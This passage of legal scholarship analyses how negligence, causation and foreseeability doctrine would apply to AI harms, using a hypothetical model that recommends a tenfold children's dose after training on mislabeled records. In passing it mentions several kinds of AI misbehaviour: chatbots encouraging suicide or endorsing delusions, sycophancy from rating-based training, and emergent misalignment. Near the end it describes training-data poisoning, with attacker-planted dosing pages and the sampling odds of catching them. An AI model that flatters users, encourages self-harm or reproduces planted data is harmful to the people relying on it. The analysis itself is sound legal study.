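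The attributable share is a minimum because the formula assumes that the faulty records never prevented an error. If training on them also corrected some answers that the clean model would have gotten wrong, more of the remaining errors are new, and the records could have caused most of them even at 3 in 1,000. Error rates alone can't show whether that happened, so the family would need other evidence.

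Rates this low take many trials to measure. With only 1,000 questions for each version of the model, the difference between 2 errors and 5 could easily be due to chance. But an expert can ask each version 100,000 questions and repeat the training several times to check whether the difference persists.

The choice of questions may matter more than their number. How broadly one defines the group of comparable cases often determines the answer, which Abraham calls the reference-class problem. Suppose the expert asks each version 10,000 questions about children's doses, 500 of them about the syrup. The clean version gets 20 wrong, including 1 about the syrup. The version trained on the faulty records gets 30 wrong, including 11 about the syrup. The records account for 33 percent of all the errors but 91 percent of the errors about the syrup. The second figure is probably the better evidence because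 it covers questions closer to the one the nurse asked. If the expert narrowed the group much further, say to the nurse's exact wording, the other side could object that the result depended on a quirk of phrasing.

In medical malpractice, some states soften the all-or-nothing outcome by letting patients sue for a lost chance of a better result. The New Mexico Supreme Court accepted such claims in *Alberts v. Schultz* (1999), even when that chance was below 50 percent. The case concerned a man who lost his leg after two doctors allegedly delayed treatment. The plaintiffs still lost, because their expert could not say that prompt treatment would probably have improved the odds of saving the leg. The court described the claim as one against a health-care provider that fails to give the best treatment for an existing condition. That description doesn't obviously cover an overdose, and it fits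 a data vendor even less.

### The careless part of the conduct

A plaintiff must also show that the careless aspect of the defendant's conduct caused the injury, not just that the conduct as a whole did. Scholars call this tortious-aspect causation. In *Zuchowicz*, staff at a naval hospital mistakenly prescribed 1,600 milligrams a day of the drug Danocrine, twice the maximum recommended dose, and the patient developed a fatal lung disease. Calabresi wrote that proving Danocrine caused the disease would not have been enough, because the careless act was the overdose. A correct dose might also have caused the disease.

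This requirement helps settle whether an expert should delete the suspect records or correct them, because the right comparison is with what a careful defendant would have done. A careful labeling firm would have labeled the records correctly, so in the claim against the firm, the expert should correct them. If the base-model developer should have sampled the dataset and rejected it, the expert should delete the records in the claim against the developer. If the two experiments gave different results, the family could prove cause against one company but not the other.

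In the claim against the fine-tuner, the careless act was failing to test the tool, and the family would have to show that a reasonable test would have caught the error. At an error rate of 5 in 1,000, a test of 100 questions has a 39 percent chance of producing at least one tenfold dose, and a test of 200 has a 63 percent chance. The family would therefore need to convince the jury that reasonable care required at least 139 questions, the smallest number more likely than not to reveal the error, and that the fine-tuner would have acted on a single failure.

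### Whether opacity makes the burden impossible

In *The Case for AI Liability*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2025) argues that this burden will prevent people who deserve compensation from getting it. A victim may have to identify a specific precaution that would have prevented the injury, "which may not be possible". Ramakrishnan sets out a version of the argument in which the obstacle is the model's opacity. A family might prove that a developer skipped a safety test, but nobody can trace the connection from the missing test through the model's inner workings to the harmful answer.

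*Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) also puts this "black box" problem at the center of the debate over AI liability. *Legal Causation and AI* (2024) lists it as one of two core problems for the law's causal rules; the other is the autonomy of AI systems.

Weil proposes strict liability, which would make developers pay for harm without proof that they were careless. The family would no longer need to show what a better test would have found. Strict liability would help much less against the data vendor, because the family would still have to connect the vendor's records to the wrong answer. Wagner (2024) observes that causation matters even more under strict liability, because a court can't use fault to help identify who is responsible.

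Ramakrishnan answers that a court can judge a model by its behavior and its maker's decisions without understanding its inner workings, just as it can judge a driver without understanding the driver's brain. He argues mainly from history that courts have often relaxed the ordinary rules of proof when those rules would shut out a whole category of people with plausible claims. Juries usually decide carelessness and cause in a single verdict, so strong proof of carelessness can easily make up for weak proof of cause. In a 1962 case he cites, a ship's captain chose not to search for a sailor who had fallen overboard and had last been seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could show that a search would probably have saved the sailor, but the appeals court still ordered the defendant to pay full damages.

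Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree partly about how broadly a court will define the careless act. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, expects a narrow definition. When the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the driver should have chosen such a large vehicle. Ramakrishnan thinks that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. He points to a 2014 decision in which Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty by marketing a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. If releasing the dosing tool was the careless act, cause is easy to prove, because the nurse would never have seen the answer without the release. But the family would then have to convince the jury that a careful company would not have released the tool, which is hard when the tool avoids this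 error 995 times in 1,000.

Ramakrishnan is right that courts relax proof requirements, and his examples make Weil's strongest claim look too pessimistic. But each doctrine they have used has its own conditions, few of which fit training data well.

### Inferring cause from carelessness

The heeding presumption, one of Ramakrishnan's examples, helps plaintiffs who never received a proper warning. Without it, they would have to prove that they would have followed one, so courts let them reach a jury on fairly weak evidence. In the dosing case, if the vendor knew that nobody had checked the units and didn't tell the base-model developer, the family could ask the court to presume that the developer would have heeded a warning and screened the records. The court would have to extend a rule built around injured users to a corporate buyer of data, and the vendor could rebut the presumption by showing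 that the developer routinely ignored such warnings. The presumption would also not prove that the records changed the model's answer.

The appeals court in *Zuchowicz* went further, upholding an award of $1,034,286.02 even though the lung disease was so rare that a national registry recorded only 197 cases between the mid-1980s and 1992, and nobody had formally studied such high doses of the drug. Calabresi reasoned that if an act is careless because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a judge or jury may infer that the carelessness caused it. The careless party then has to bring evidence that it did not. Other courts have reasoned similarly about falls on dark stairs. In *Hinman v. Sobocienski* (1991), Alaska's Supreme Court let a tenant's claim proceed although she could show only that the stairs were dangerous and that she had been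 lying injured at the bottom.

This rule seems to favor the family. Writing the wrong unit in a child's dosing record is careless because someone may give a child the wrong dose. The size of the error also helps, since confusing milligrams with milliliters of this syrup produces exactly a tenfold overdose. Similarly, one expert in *Zuchowicz* relied on the timing of the patient's illness to conclude that the overdose caused it.

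Abraham doubts that the evidence in *Zuchowicz* was sufficient, because nobody had ever known the drug to cause that disease. He suggests that inferring cause from carelessness makes most sense when the plaintiff can't prove cause in the usual way, when there is no other plausible cause, and when the defendant can't refute the plaintiff's choice of comparison group. The dosing claim has trouble meeting the first two conditions. If the records entered during fine-tuning, an expert can run the experiment, and a court might reasonably expect the family to pay for it. Other causes are also plausible, since a misplaced decimal point produces a tenfold error too, and even the clean model makes the mistake 2 times in 1,000. The family's case for the inference would be strongest if the records entered during pretraining and no affordable experiment could show whether they caused the error.

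### When several suppliers could be responsible

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't tell whose gun it came from, so each man was only 50 percent likely to have shot him. The California Supreme Court made each shooter prove that he hadn't caused the injury and held both liable when neither could.

The rule would fit a case in which two careless vendors sold faulty dosing datasets and only one dataset produced the wrong answer. It is less useful in the dosing example, where the labeling firm, vendor, developer and fine-tuner all contributed to the same sequence of events. It also depends on knowing that one of the careless defendants caused the harm. If the model could have learned the wrong dose from an ordinary web page, the case resembles a hunting accident in which a stranger may have fired the shot.

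The same court went further in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Doctors had prescribed the hormone DES to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage, and some of the women's daughters developed cancer years later. About 200 companies had made the drug, and a daughter usually couldn't discover which one had made the pills her mother took. The court allowed a claim to proceed against companies that together had sold a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each company would pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it couldn't have made the pills. As Abraham explains, this method bases a company's damages on the probability that its product caused the injury.

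That arithmetic works because DES was interchangeable. The companies used the same formula, so a company with 10 percent of the sales created about 10 percent of the risk. Datasets are rarely interchangeable. Two collections of medical text can be the same size and contain very different errors, some examples influence a model much more than others, and the same records can affect two base models differently. A vendor's share of the words or records in a training set is therefore a poor measure of its share of the risk. Most American courts refused to extend market-share liability to asbestos products because the products differed in how much fiber they contained and how dangerous it was. In 2005, however, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a comparable claim against makers of lead pigments that were not chemically identical.

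A mother who took DES might have used only one company's pills, but no one knew which company's. A model, by contrast, trains on records from all its vendors. If the developer documented its sources well, the family may know exactly who supplied the data but not whose data contributed to the harm, and market shares can't establish that.

The analogy is much closer when vendors resell copies of the same dataset. If three vendors sold the developer identical sets of mislabeled records, and the developer's files don't show which copy it used for training, the records are as interchangeable as the pills. The family could argue from *Sindell* that each vendor should pay in proportion to its sales. No court has ruled on such a claim, and the family would first have to prove that the shared records caused the wrong answer.

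The asbestos cases offer a better model for blended data. Workers often breathed fibers from many companies' products over decades, and no test could show which fibers caused a cancer. Ramakrishnan considers these cases the most important examples of relaxed proof in practice, although courts were not always open about it. In 1997, the California Supreme Court held that a worker could satisfy the causation requirement by showing that a company's product was a substantial factor in his risk of cancer. English judges have also relaxed the proof required for mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. In a 2011 case, the UK Supreme Court held an employer liable although its asbestos had raised the victim's risk by only 18 percent.

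Under the English rule, the dosing claim that failed at 3 errors in 1,000 would succeed, because the records raised the risk by 50 percent. But a court would need a good reason to extend the rule that far. Mesothelioma rarely has any cause except asbestos, so judges could be fairly sure that some careless company or employer had caused the illness, whereas a language model's wrong answers have many innocent causes. English judges have also kept the exception narrow, applying it where science can't establish whose exposure did the harm, and science can often establish the source of harm when the data was added in fine-tuning.

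### Missing records

The family's case may be easier to prove if the defendant destroys evidence. Under the federal rules of procedure, a judge can act when a party fails to take reasonable steps to keep electronic information for a lawsuit and nobody can replace it. If the loss hurts the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the damage. The judge can tell the jury to presume that the information was unfavorable to the party that lost it only after finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. State rules vary.

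A developer could face that instruction if it deleted its saved copies of the model after hearing about the child's injury, but probably not if it deleted them months earlier to free up storage, because the duty to keep evidence generally starts when a party can anticipate a lawsuit. The instruction affects only the party responsible for the loss. A jury could presume that the missing files would have hurt the developer's case, but the vendor did not delete them and could object to any presumption against itself.

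*Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), which Ramakrishnan cites for another point, could help when a developer never recorded where its training data came from. A father and son drowned in a motel pool, and nobody saw what happened. State law required either a lifeguard or a sign warning that there was none, and the motel had neither. The California Supreme Court made the motel prove that its violation hadn't caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. A family could argue by analogy that a developer should bear the burden of proof if a careful company would have kept the missing records. The argument would be much stronger if a statute required those records, as one required the lifeguard or sign.

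### Inferring carelessness from the model's behavior

Ramakrishnan's proposed malfunction inference would allow a jury to infer that the developer was careless once the plaintiff proves that the model's behavior caused the injury, whereas in the causal-link cases the jury infers cause from proof of carelessness. His main examples are a chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide and one that endorses a psychotic user's belief that his mother is plotting to kill him. He argues that such behavior strongly suggests that the developer either missed a serious risk that a reasonable precaution would have revealed or knew about the risk and released the model anyway.

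The proposal builds on *res ipsa loquitur*, a doctrine that lets a jury infer carelessness from the kind of accident that carelessness usually causes. Ramakrishnan suggests that a court could define a malfunction either as conduct that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a person did it, or as a violation of a clear expectation of safety. In a stronger version of his proposal, the developer has to prove that it took reasonable care. Either version would help plaintiffs who can't find an expert witness, a real possibility because many independent specialists used to work for the leading AI companies and may still own stock in them.

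The tenfold dose is a less obvious malfunction than those examples. It could meet the second definition, because nurses surely expect a dosing tool not to recommend ten times the right amount. But a model trained on clean data also makes this mistake occasionally, so the jury might conclude that careful developers have such accidents too.

Ramakrishnan designed the inference for developers of foundation models. By the same reasoning, it could also apply to the fine-tuner, which built the dosing tool and told clinics what it was for. It would be weaker against the clinic, whose carelessness depends on how it chose the tool and supervised the nurse. It would barely apply to the data vendor or the labeling firm, because a wrong answer doesn't show whether the fault lay in the data, the training or the testing. To show that either was careless, the family would need to obtain the dataset and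 find the wrong units in it.

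## What has to be foreseeable

Suppose the family proves that the mislabeled records probably caused the tenfold dose. Each company in the chain can still argue that it could not have foreseen the injury. Whether that argument works depends on how specifically the company had to foresee it. Anyone who works with language models can foresee that one will sometimes give a wrong answer, but no one could have foreseen this model's answer to this nurse on this day. A court has to settle on a description somewhere between these two, without a legal formula for choosing it.

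### Duty, breach and proximate cause

Courts consider foreseeability at three points in a negligence claim. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) explains that an American judge decides whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care. A jury usually decides whether the defendant breached that duty and whether the breach was a proximate cause of the injury. In England, a judge sitting alone decides all three questions in almost every negligence case.

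A judge who finds no duty can end a case before a jury hears it, and states differ on how much foreseeability matters to that decision. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider it when deciding duty, partly because they think juries should weigh the facts. Oregon courts effectively presume it. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty unless there are strong policy reasons against it. New York courts look closely at the facts of each case, including the relationship between the parties. A family suing a distant data vendor would therefore probably find it harder to reach a jury in New York than in Arizona.

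On breach, the jury considers how likely an injury was, how serious it might be, and what precautions the defendant could have taken. Judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A defendant is careless if

$$B < P \times L,$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of an injury without it, and $L$ the size of the loss. Say the vendor could have checked every children's record for $20,000, and skipping the check created a 1 percent chance of a $3 million injury. The expected loss is $30,000, so the vendor should have checked. $P$ includes only what a reasonable person could have known at the time, so a danger that nobody could have known about adds nothing to it.

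A jury can find breach even if no one could have foreseen the exact injury. Abungu repeats an example of two friends who drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they are equally negligent because they created the same dangers.

To determine proximate cause, the jury decides whether the actual injury was the general kind of harm that made the conduct dangerous. According to Abungu, a plaintiff can lose on this question because the type of injury was unforeseeable, the chain of events was too unexpected, or the victim was outside the group at risk.

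### The leading cases

The best-known American case concerns which victims a defendant must foresee. Guards on a New York railroad platform were helping a man onto a moving train when they knocked a package from his arms. It held fireworks, which exploded, and the shock toppled scales many feet away, which injured Helen Palsgraf. In *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co*, Chief Judge Cardozo (1928) wrote that "the risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed" and concluded that the guards had not been negligent toward her, because nothing about a small parcel covered in newspaper suggested danger to someone so far away.

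A children's dosing record is very different from the parcel in *Palsgraf*, because anyone who reads the record can see who might get hurt. The number sequences that made a model prefer owls are much more like the parcel, because they looked innocent.

Judge William Andrews, dissenting in *Palsgraf*, thought that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large and that proximate cause should limit liability. He compared causes to streams that run into a river until "no trace of separation remains", a description that also fits blended training data. States that no longer consider foreseeability when deciding duty are closer to Andrews than to Cardozo.

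Under the leading English authority, the type of harm must be foreseeable. In 1951 a ship called the *Wagon Mound* spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil fouled the slipways of a nearby dock, and welding there later set it on fire. The trial judge found that the ship's operator could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. Under *Polemis*, a 1921 English decision about a ship destroyed by a spark from a falling board, a careless defendant had to pay for every direct consequence, foreseeable or not. Viscount Simonds (1961) rejected this rule in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd*, decided by the Privy Council, which heard appeals from Australia. A defendant who could foresee the fouling therefore did not have to pay for the fire.

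The owners of two ships damaged in the same fire later sued the same defendant and won. They presented different evidence, and in 1966 the Privy Council held that a reasonable ship's engineer would have recognized a small but real risk of fire. The outcome of a claim can therefore depend heavily on what the plaintiff proves about the knowledge available at the time.

The way the harm happens usually doesn't have to be foreseeable. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), post office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell into the hole while an eight-year-old boy was playing there, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords accepted that nobody could have expected an explosion, but held the defendant liable because the workers should have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a lamp.

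A Mississippi court took this reasoning further in *United Novelty v. Daniels* (1949). A young man was cleaning a coin-operated machine with gasoline in a small room where a heater had an open flame. A rat ran out of the machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back, and the machine exploded and killed him. The court held his employer liable because the danger of using gasoline near a flame was obvious, even though no one could have predicted the rat.

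Courts sometimes describe an event so narrowly that it counts as unforeseeable. In *Doughty v. Turner* (1964), a cover slid into a vat of very hot liquid, and an unexpected chemical reaction threw the liquid over a worker. The worker lost because the English Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash, which was foreseeable. The court could have described the injury more broadly, as a burn from splashing.

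The Restatement (Third) of Torts is meant to bring these cases under one test, whether the harm came from one of the risks that made the conduct careless. In a standard illustration, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child. If the child drops the gun and breaks a toe, the hunter isn't liable, because the risk that made handing it over careless was that someone might get shot. Lior points out that the Restatement leaves how generally to describe the risk to the "judgment and common sense" of whoever decides the facts.

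### How the description changes the result

Any accident can look unforeseeable if it is described in enough detail. In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane shows this with the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian because its software did not allow for jaywalkers. Rane suggests that the training data might have included jaywalkers but none with red hair. The company could then truthfully claim that it never foresaw a danger to red-haired jaywalkers, but that would be a terrible reason to excuse it.

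The child's injury in the dosing case can likewise result from a wrong answer, a wrong dose, or a unit error in children's records. The table gives a likely answer for each party, though no court has ruled on such facts.

| Party | A wrong answer | A wrong dose | A unit error in children's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling firm | Foreseeable if it knew the records would train an AI system | Foreseeable from the records themselves | Foreseeable, because its job was to mark units |
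| Data vendor | Foreseeable | Foreseeable | Foreseeable, because it ordered the unit labels |
| Base-model developer | Foreseeable | Probably foreseeable, because it trained on dosing records | Doubtful, unless it sampled the records or received a warning |
| Fine-tuner | Foreseeable | Foreseeable, because clinics would ask for doses | Doubtful, unless it knew about the dataset |
| Clinic | Foreseeable | Foreseeable | Unlikely |

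A narrow description works against the labeling firm and the vendor here, even though they were the companies furthest from the child, because they handled the faulty records most directly. They would do better to argue about the sequence of events, saying that they never expected a developer to put the records into a general-purpose model, another company to adapt that model for clinics, and a nurse to miss a tenfold error. Under *Hughes* and *United Novelty*, this argument is weak if a wrong dose was the obvious danger. It would be stronger if the vendor had sold the records only for billing research.

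The Restatement's question limits the choice of description because the plaintiff has to say what was careless. Failing to check the units and failing to test the tool's answers were both careless because a patient might get the wrong dose, and that is what happened. In both claims, the middle column is the natural description, and the harm falls within it.

The broadest description also has a drawback for the family. Every developer knows that its model will sometimes be wrong, so proving that a wrong answer was foreseeable does almost nothing to show which precaution a careful developer would have taken. A more specific danger is harder to prove foreseeable, but it gives the family a much stronger argument for a specific precaution, such as testing children's doses against a reference book.

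### Whether unpredictability is a defense

A developer may argue that even its own engineers can't predict what a large model will do, so no particular harm is foreseeable. Lior, Abungu and Rane all reject this, for different reasons.

Lior divides AI failures into malfunctions, misuse and misalignment, in which a system pursues goals other than the ones people gave it. Harm from a malfunction is usually foreseeable, and a wrong dose fits best in this group. Misalignment is a harder case because experts warn about it in general but can't say what form it will take. Lior wants courts to ask only whether some form of misalignment was foreseeable. Companies know that the problem is inherent in the technology and sell it anyway. Under a narrower test, they could all escape liability and would have less reason to be careful.

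This argument is persuasive about who chose to take the risk, but misalignment is too broad a category to limit liability much. Lior's example is a thought experiment in which an AI system ordered to make paper clips uses up the earth. If misalignment covers everything from flattery to the destruction of the earth, proximate cause would exclude almost nothing. A court could instead define the risk by the training method. A developer that rewards its model for high user ratings can foresee that the model will tell users what they want to hear. If a user then stops taking his medication because the model agreed with him, the harm falls within that foreseeable risk.

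According to Abungu, developers choose large neural networks over simpler models such as decision trees because the networks perform better, and they deliberately let AI agents decide how to carry out a task. Abungu argues that a company that accepts unpredictability in exchange for performance shouldn't be able to use that unpredictability as an excuse.

Abungu would change only how courts decide duty. When an autonomous agent injures someone through malfunction, misuse or misalignment, the judge would treat the injury as foreseeable without examining how it happened. In states that presume a duty, only extraordinary reasons such as national security could defeat it. Juries would still examine the facts when they decide breach and proximate cause. Abungu gives the example of a hospital scheduling agent that wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. In a state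 that follows New York's approach, the developer might get the claim dismissed because nobody could have predicted that particular scheduling error. Under his rule, the family would reach a jury, and the developer could still try to show that it had tested the agent properly.

One could object that neural networks are inherently opaque, but Abungu answers that using one is still a choice. That is true, but no decision tree can do what a general-purpose language model does, so a court could hardly call choosing a neural network careless in itself. His argument is stronger against the fine-tuner in the dosing case, which could have made its tool look up doses in a checked database.

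The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating also object that liability for unforeseeable harm won't produce more precaution, because nobody can guard against what they can't foresee. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still limit liability at the two later stages, and that easier access to a jury might itself push developers toward more transparent designs.

His proposal would do little for the family in the dosing case. It covers agents that carry out many steps with little or no human supervision, whereas the clinic's tool answers a question and a nurse decides what to do. It also applies only to AI developers. A data vendor or labeling firm did not choose the model's design, so the reason for the rule doesn't apply to them.

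Rane is the most useful source on training data. People can usually anticipate one another's behavior because they share common sense and experience, but they can't anticipate an AI system this way. Its developer can still know that the same question may produce different answers on different occasions, and that the system will reproduce patterns in its training data, including unwanted ones. Rane describes an image classifier that seemed to recognize wolves but had learned to detect snow, because so many of the wolf photographs had snow in the background.

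If a court accepts this argument, a developer that trains a model on wrong doses will struggle to claim that a wrong dose in its output was unforeseeable. The argument is limited because Rane also says that some strange behavior probably comes from the training data in ways nobody can explain. A developer can foresee that its model will copy errors, but it can't foresee every odd way the model might generalize from them.

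Rane wants courts to presume that AI behaves less predictably than people do, and that nobody should use AI where its decisions could seriously hurt people. A company could rebut these presumptions by publishing detailed test results, letting outsiders test the system on a realistic sample of its uses, and sharing the data and code behind its tests. It would also need a fresh review before anyone put the system to a new use. Turning a general model into a dosing tool, as the fine-tuner did, is a new use. No court has adopted these presumptions. The second would be a drastic change because it would make the defendant justify using AI at all.

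Rane also argues that ordinary people shouldn't have to foresee what an AI system will do. That would protect the child's parents if they had used the tool at home. It helps the clinic much less, because a nurse doesn't need to understand AI to notice that a dose is ten times too high for a child.

### When everyone could have foreseen the harm

Defining the harm broadly makes it easier to show that a party could have foreseen it, but this is true for every party. Yao (2026) raises this objection to Lior's approach in *Acting with AI*. General foreseeability can help establish that someone owed a duty of care, but it doesn't show how to divide fault among several parties. The first column of the table illustrates the problem, because its entries are nearly the same for all five parties.

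Yao would have courts examine the log of the interaction to find where the system departed from what its user had authorized. This could work well for AI agents. In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot at Davos and woke to find that it had agreed to a sponsorship costing about $31,000. The approach would help much less in the dosing case, because the log would show the nurse's question and the model's answer but not who mislabeled the records before training began.

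Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* that human and machine contributions are often impossible to separate. They would go further and replace the search for causes with strict or no-fault liability for whole enterprises or sectors. The family might then get paid sooner, but someone would still have to decide whether an outside labeling firm belonged to the enterprise.

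Yao's objection is right, but it doesn't justify defining the harm narrowly. Courts use foreseeability to decide whether a party is liable at all, and they have other rules to divide damages among liable parties. A court could use the general description of the harm to decide liability and the details to divide damages. A vendor that knew its unit labels were unreliable is more to blame than a developer that knew only that datasets contain mistakes, even if both could have foreseen a wrong dose.

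### How a company learns of a danger

Lawyers call information that makes a danger foreseeable "notice". A company has actual notice if it knew of the danger, and constructive notice if a reasonable company in its position would have known.

Published research can give constructive notice. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and expected them to keep up with scientific discoveries. If courts treat base-model developers the same way, a developer could not claim ignorance of the published backdoor experiments. But Abungu notes that courts consider what the defendant knew or should have known at the time, so a paper published in 2025 could not have given notice to a vendor that sold its data in 2023.

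The family in the dosing case would hardly need machine-learning research to show that the harm was foreseeable, because nurses and pharmacists have long known that confusing milligrams with milliliters can cause an overdose. Research matters more when bad data causes a kind of harm that common sense wouldn't predict. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on careless medical advice, and the model then encourages a user to commit violence in a conversation that has nothing to do with medicine. Before researchers discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, the seller of that advice could have foreseen bad medical answers but not encouragement of violence, much as the *Wagon Mound*'s operator could foresee fouled slipways but not a fire. Now that the experiments are public, the defense that such harm was unforeseeable is much weaker, at least for a developer.

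A disputed finding can also give notice, though of less than a settled one would. A developer that knows of the dispute over subliminal learning has a reason to test data that another model generated, but the dispute doesn't prove that using such data is careless. Choi's view that developers need not use cutting-edge techniques concerns only adopting untested remedies, not knowing about dangers.

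Incident reports can be more specific. If another clinic had told the fine-tuner about a tenfold dose three months before the child's injury, the fine-tuner would have had actual notice. American courts often admit evidence of earlier accidents to prove notice if they were similar enough, which again depends on how the harm is described. An earlier wrong dose for an adult would probably count, but an invented legal citation probably wouldn't. A company can also learn of a risk from a competitor's public account. For example, other developers could learn from OpenAI's explanation of the sycophantic GPT-4o update that training on user ratings might encourage harmful flattery.

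A company's own tests are often the best evidence against it. The law generally attributes to a company what its employees learn in their work, so an engineer's message that the children's doses look wrong could be enough to show that the company knew. Not testing doesn't protect the company either, because if a reasonable developer would have run a test, the jury can find that the company should have known what the test would have shown.

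Rane writes that the main developers of closed models don't publish such tests, but OpenAI and Anthropic release system cards, which are long reports of test results, with their models. Rane expects disclosure to reduce a company's responsibility, but under existing negligence law it can also increase it. A published test may show that the company took care, but it may also prove that the company knew about the danger.

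### What a small vendor is expected to know

A small vendor can't defend itself by saying that nobody on its staff understood the danger. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) recounts the classic English case, *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837). A man built a haystack near his neighbor's land, heard repeated warnings that it might catch fire, and said he would chance it. The haystack burned, and the fire destroyed the neighbor's cottages. The man argued that he had followed his own best judgment, but the court held him to the caution of an ordinary prudent person.

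The standard still depends on the defendant's position. Courts generally expect people in a trade to know what competent members of that trade know, and to use any special knowledge they have. A vendor of medical data should know that units matter and that labelers make mistakes. It would not ordinarily have to know the results of a frontier laboratory's unpublished experiments or follow every paper on how models learn. A vendor that advertises itself as a specialist in training data for clinical AI would face a higher standard than one that resells old records. A labeler paid by the hour should follow the instructions carefully and perhaps question an absurd dose, but courts are unlikely to expect more.

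If a frontier laboratory warns its base model's data vendors about unit errors, or requires them by contract to check every children's record, those vendors have actual notice and can no longer argue that an ordinary vendor would not have known of the risk. A vendor can likewise give the laboratory notice by telling it that nobody has checked the units. No court has yet decided how much a seller of training data must know about the models trained on it, so both sides would have to argue from cases about other trades.

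## Misuse, crime and self-harm as intervening acts

The companies and the nurse in the dosing case were careless at worst. The legal question is harder when the last person to act did so on purpose, as when someone plants false data, a user seeks help with a killing, or a user takes his own life. The company will then argue that it is not liable because that act was a superseding cause.

### When an intervening act becomes a superseding cause

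For decades American courts have drawn on section 442 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the 1965 version of the American Law Institute's summary. It lists six considerations:

- whether the intervening act brought about a different kind of harm from the one the defendant's carelessness would otherwise have caused;
- whether the act or its consequences look extraordinary in hindsight;
- whether the act was independent of the situation the defendant created, or a normal result of it;
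- whether a third person's act, or failure to act, was responsible;
- whether that person wronged the victim and could be liable for it;
- how blameworthy that person was.

The list does not weight its items. The last two favor treating a crime as a superseding cause, but section 449 removes much of their effect. If the likelihood that someone would act in a certain way is one of the reasons the defendant's conduct was careless, that act does not relieve the defendant of liability, even if it is a crime. For example, a landlord who carelessly leaves a building's front door without a lock can't escape liability by blaming the burglar.

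New York's highest court applied similar ideas in *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980). A contractor installing a gas main under a street had put up only a wooden barricade to protect the workers. A driver who had neglected to take his epilepsy medicine had a seizure, and his car went through the barricade and hit a worker. Hot liquid enamel splashed over the worker and set him on fire. The contractor blamed the driver, but the court held that an intervening act does not break the causal connection if it is a normal or foreseeable consequence of the situation the defendant created. A car entering the site was the kind of accident a proper barrier should have prevented, so the jury could hold the contractor liable even though nobody could have predicted the seizure or the enamel.

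The same court had reached the opposite result two years earlier in a case about a rental car with a faulty trunk lid. The customer was standing behind the parked car, trying to close the trunk, when another car hit him. The danger of a faulty lid is that it flies open on the road and blocks the driver's view, but here the lid only happened to be the reason he was standing behind the car.

The Restatement (Third) replaces the list with two shorter rules. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with, or permits, someone else's improper conduct. Section 34 limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless, which is the same test that applies when no one else intervenes. A plaintiff who proves carelessness under section 19 has usually shown most of what section 34 requires, because the risk of the crime was the reason to take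 care. The older list gives a judge more room to excuse a careless company on the ground that the last person to act was much more at fault.

### The rule on suicide

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause almost automatically. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a passenger injured in a train collision became mentally ill and killed himself eight months later. The US Supreme Court held that his own act, rather than the collision, was the proximate cause of his death.

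Later courts developed two main exceptions. The first applies when the defendant's wrong caused a mental illness or an impulse that left the victim unable to understand the act or resist it. The second, which California courts recognize, applies when the defendant meant to cause serious distress. Under *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), the family then needs to show only that the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide.

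The second exception applies when the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide, usually because it had custody of the person or was treating them, and should have known of the danger. A psychiatric hospital can't call a patient's suicide a superseding cause when preventing it was part of the hospital's job. But in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court refused to extend this duty to pastors who had counseled a suicidal young man.

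*Nally* is an obvious precedent for a chatbot company to cite, because a chatbot, like the pastors in that case, is not a hospital. The families' best answer is that they accuse the company of making the danger worse, and the duty not to do that doesn't depend on a special relationship. *Nally* would have been a very different case if a pastor had encouraged the young man to die.

Some courts have loosened the first exception. In *Kivland v. Columbia Orthopaedic Group* (2011), a man killed himself after an operation left him in severe pain. The Missouri Supreme Court let his family try to prove that the operation caused his death without showing that he had been insane. That approach treats the cause of a suicide much like any other disputed question of causation, and an expert can give evidence on it.

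### Planted data

Suppose an attacker publishes several hundred web pages that list ten times the correct dose of the children's syrup. A base-model developer scrapes the pages, trains on them without screening and releases the model, and a child is hurt. The attacker is liable but probably anonymous, so the family sues the developer.

The developer can point to the attacker's intent and guilt, but most of the other considerations in section 442 favor the family. A planted wrong dose causes the same kind of injury as an accidental one, and now that researchers have published the backdoor experiments, an attack of this sort is hardly extraordinary. Section 449 probably decides the point. Developers screen scraped text because people tamper with it, so a developer that should have screened can't use the tampering as its excuse. No court has yet ruled on such a claim.

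The developer has better arguments about breach and cause in fact. If the false pages were as rare as the planted documents in the largest model's training text, and of average length, someone who read 10,000 random documents would have less than a 2 percent chance of finding one. They would have to read about 430,000 to have an even chance. The family therefore needs to name a better precaution than reading samples. The developer could have looked for sudden clusters of pages making the same unusual claim, or tested the finished model against a dosing reference. The test is the stronger suggestion because it can catch a wrong dose however it got into the data.

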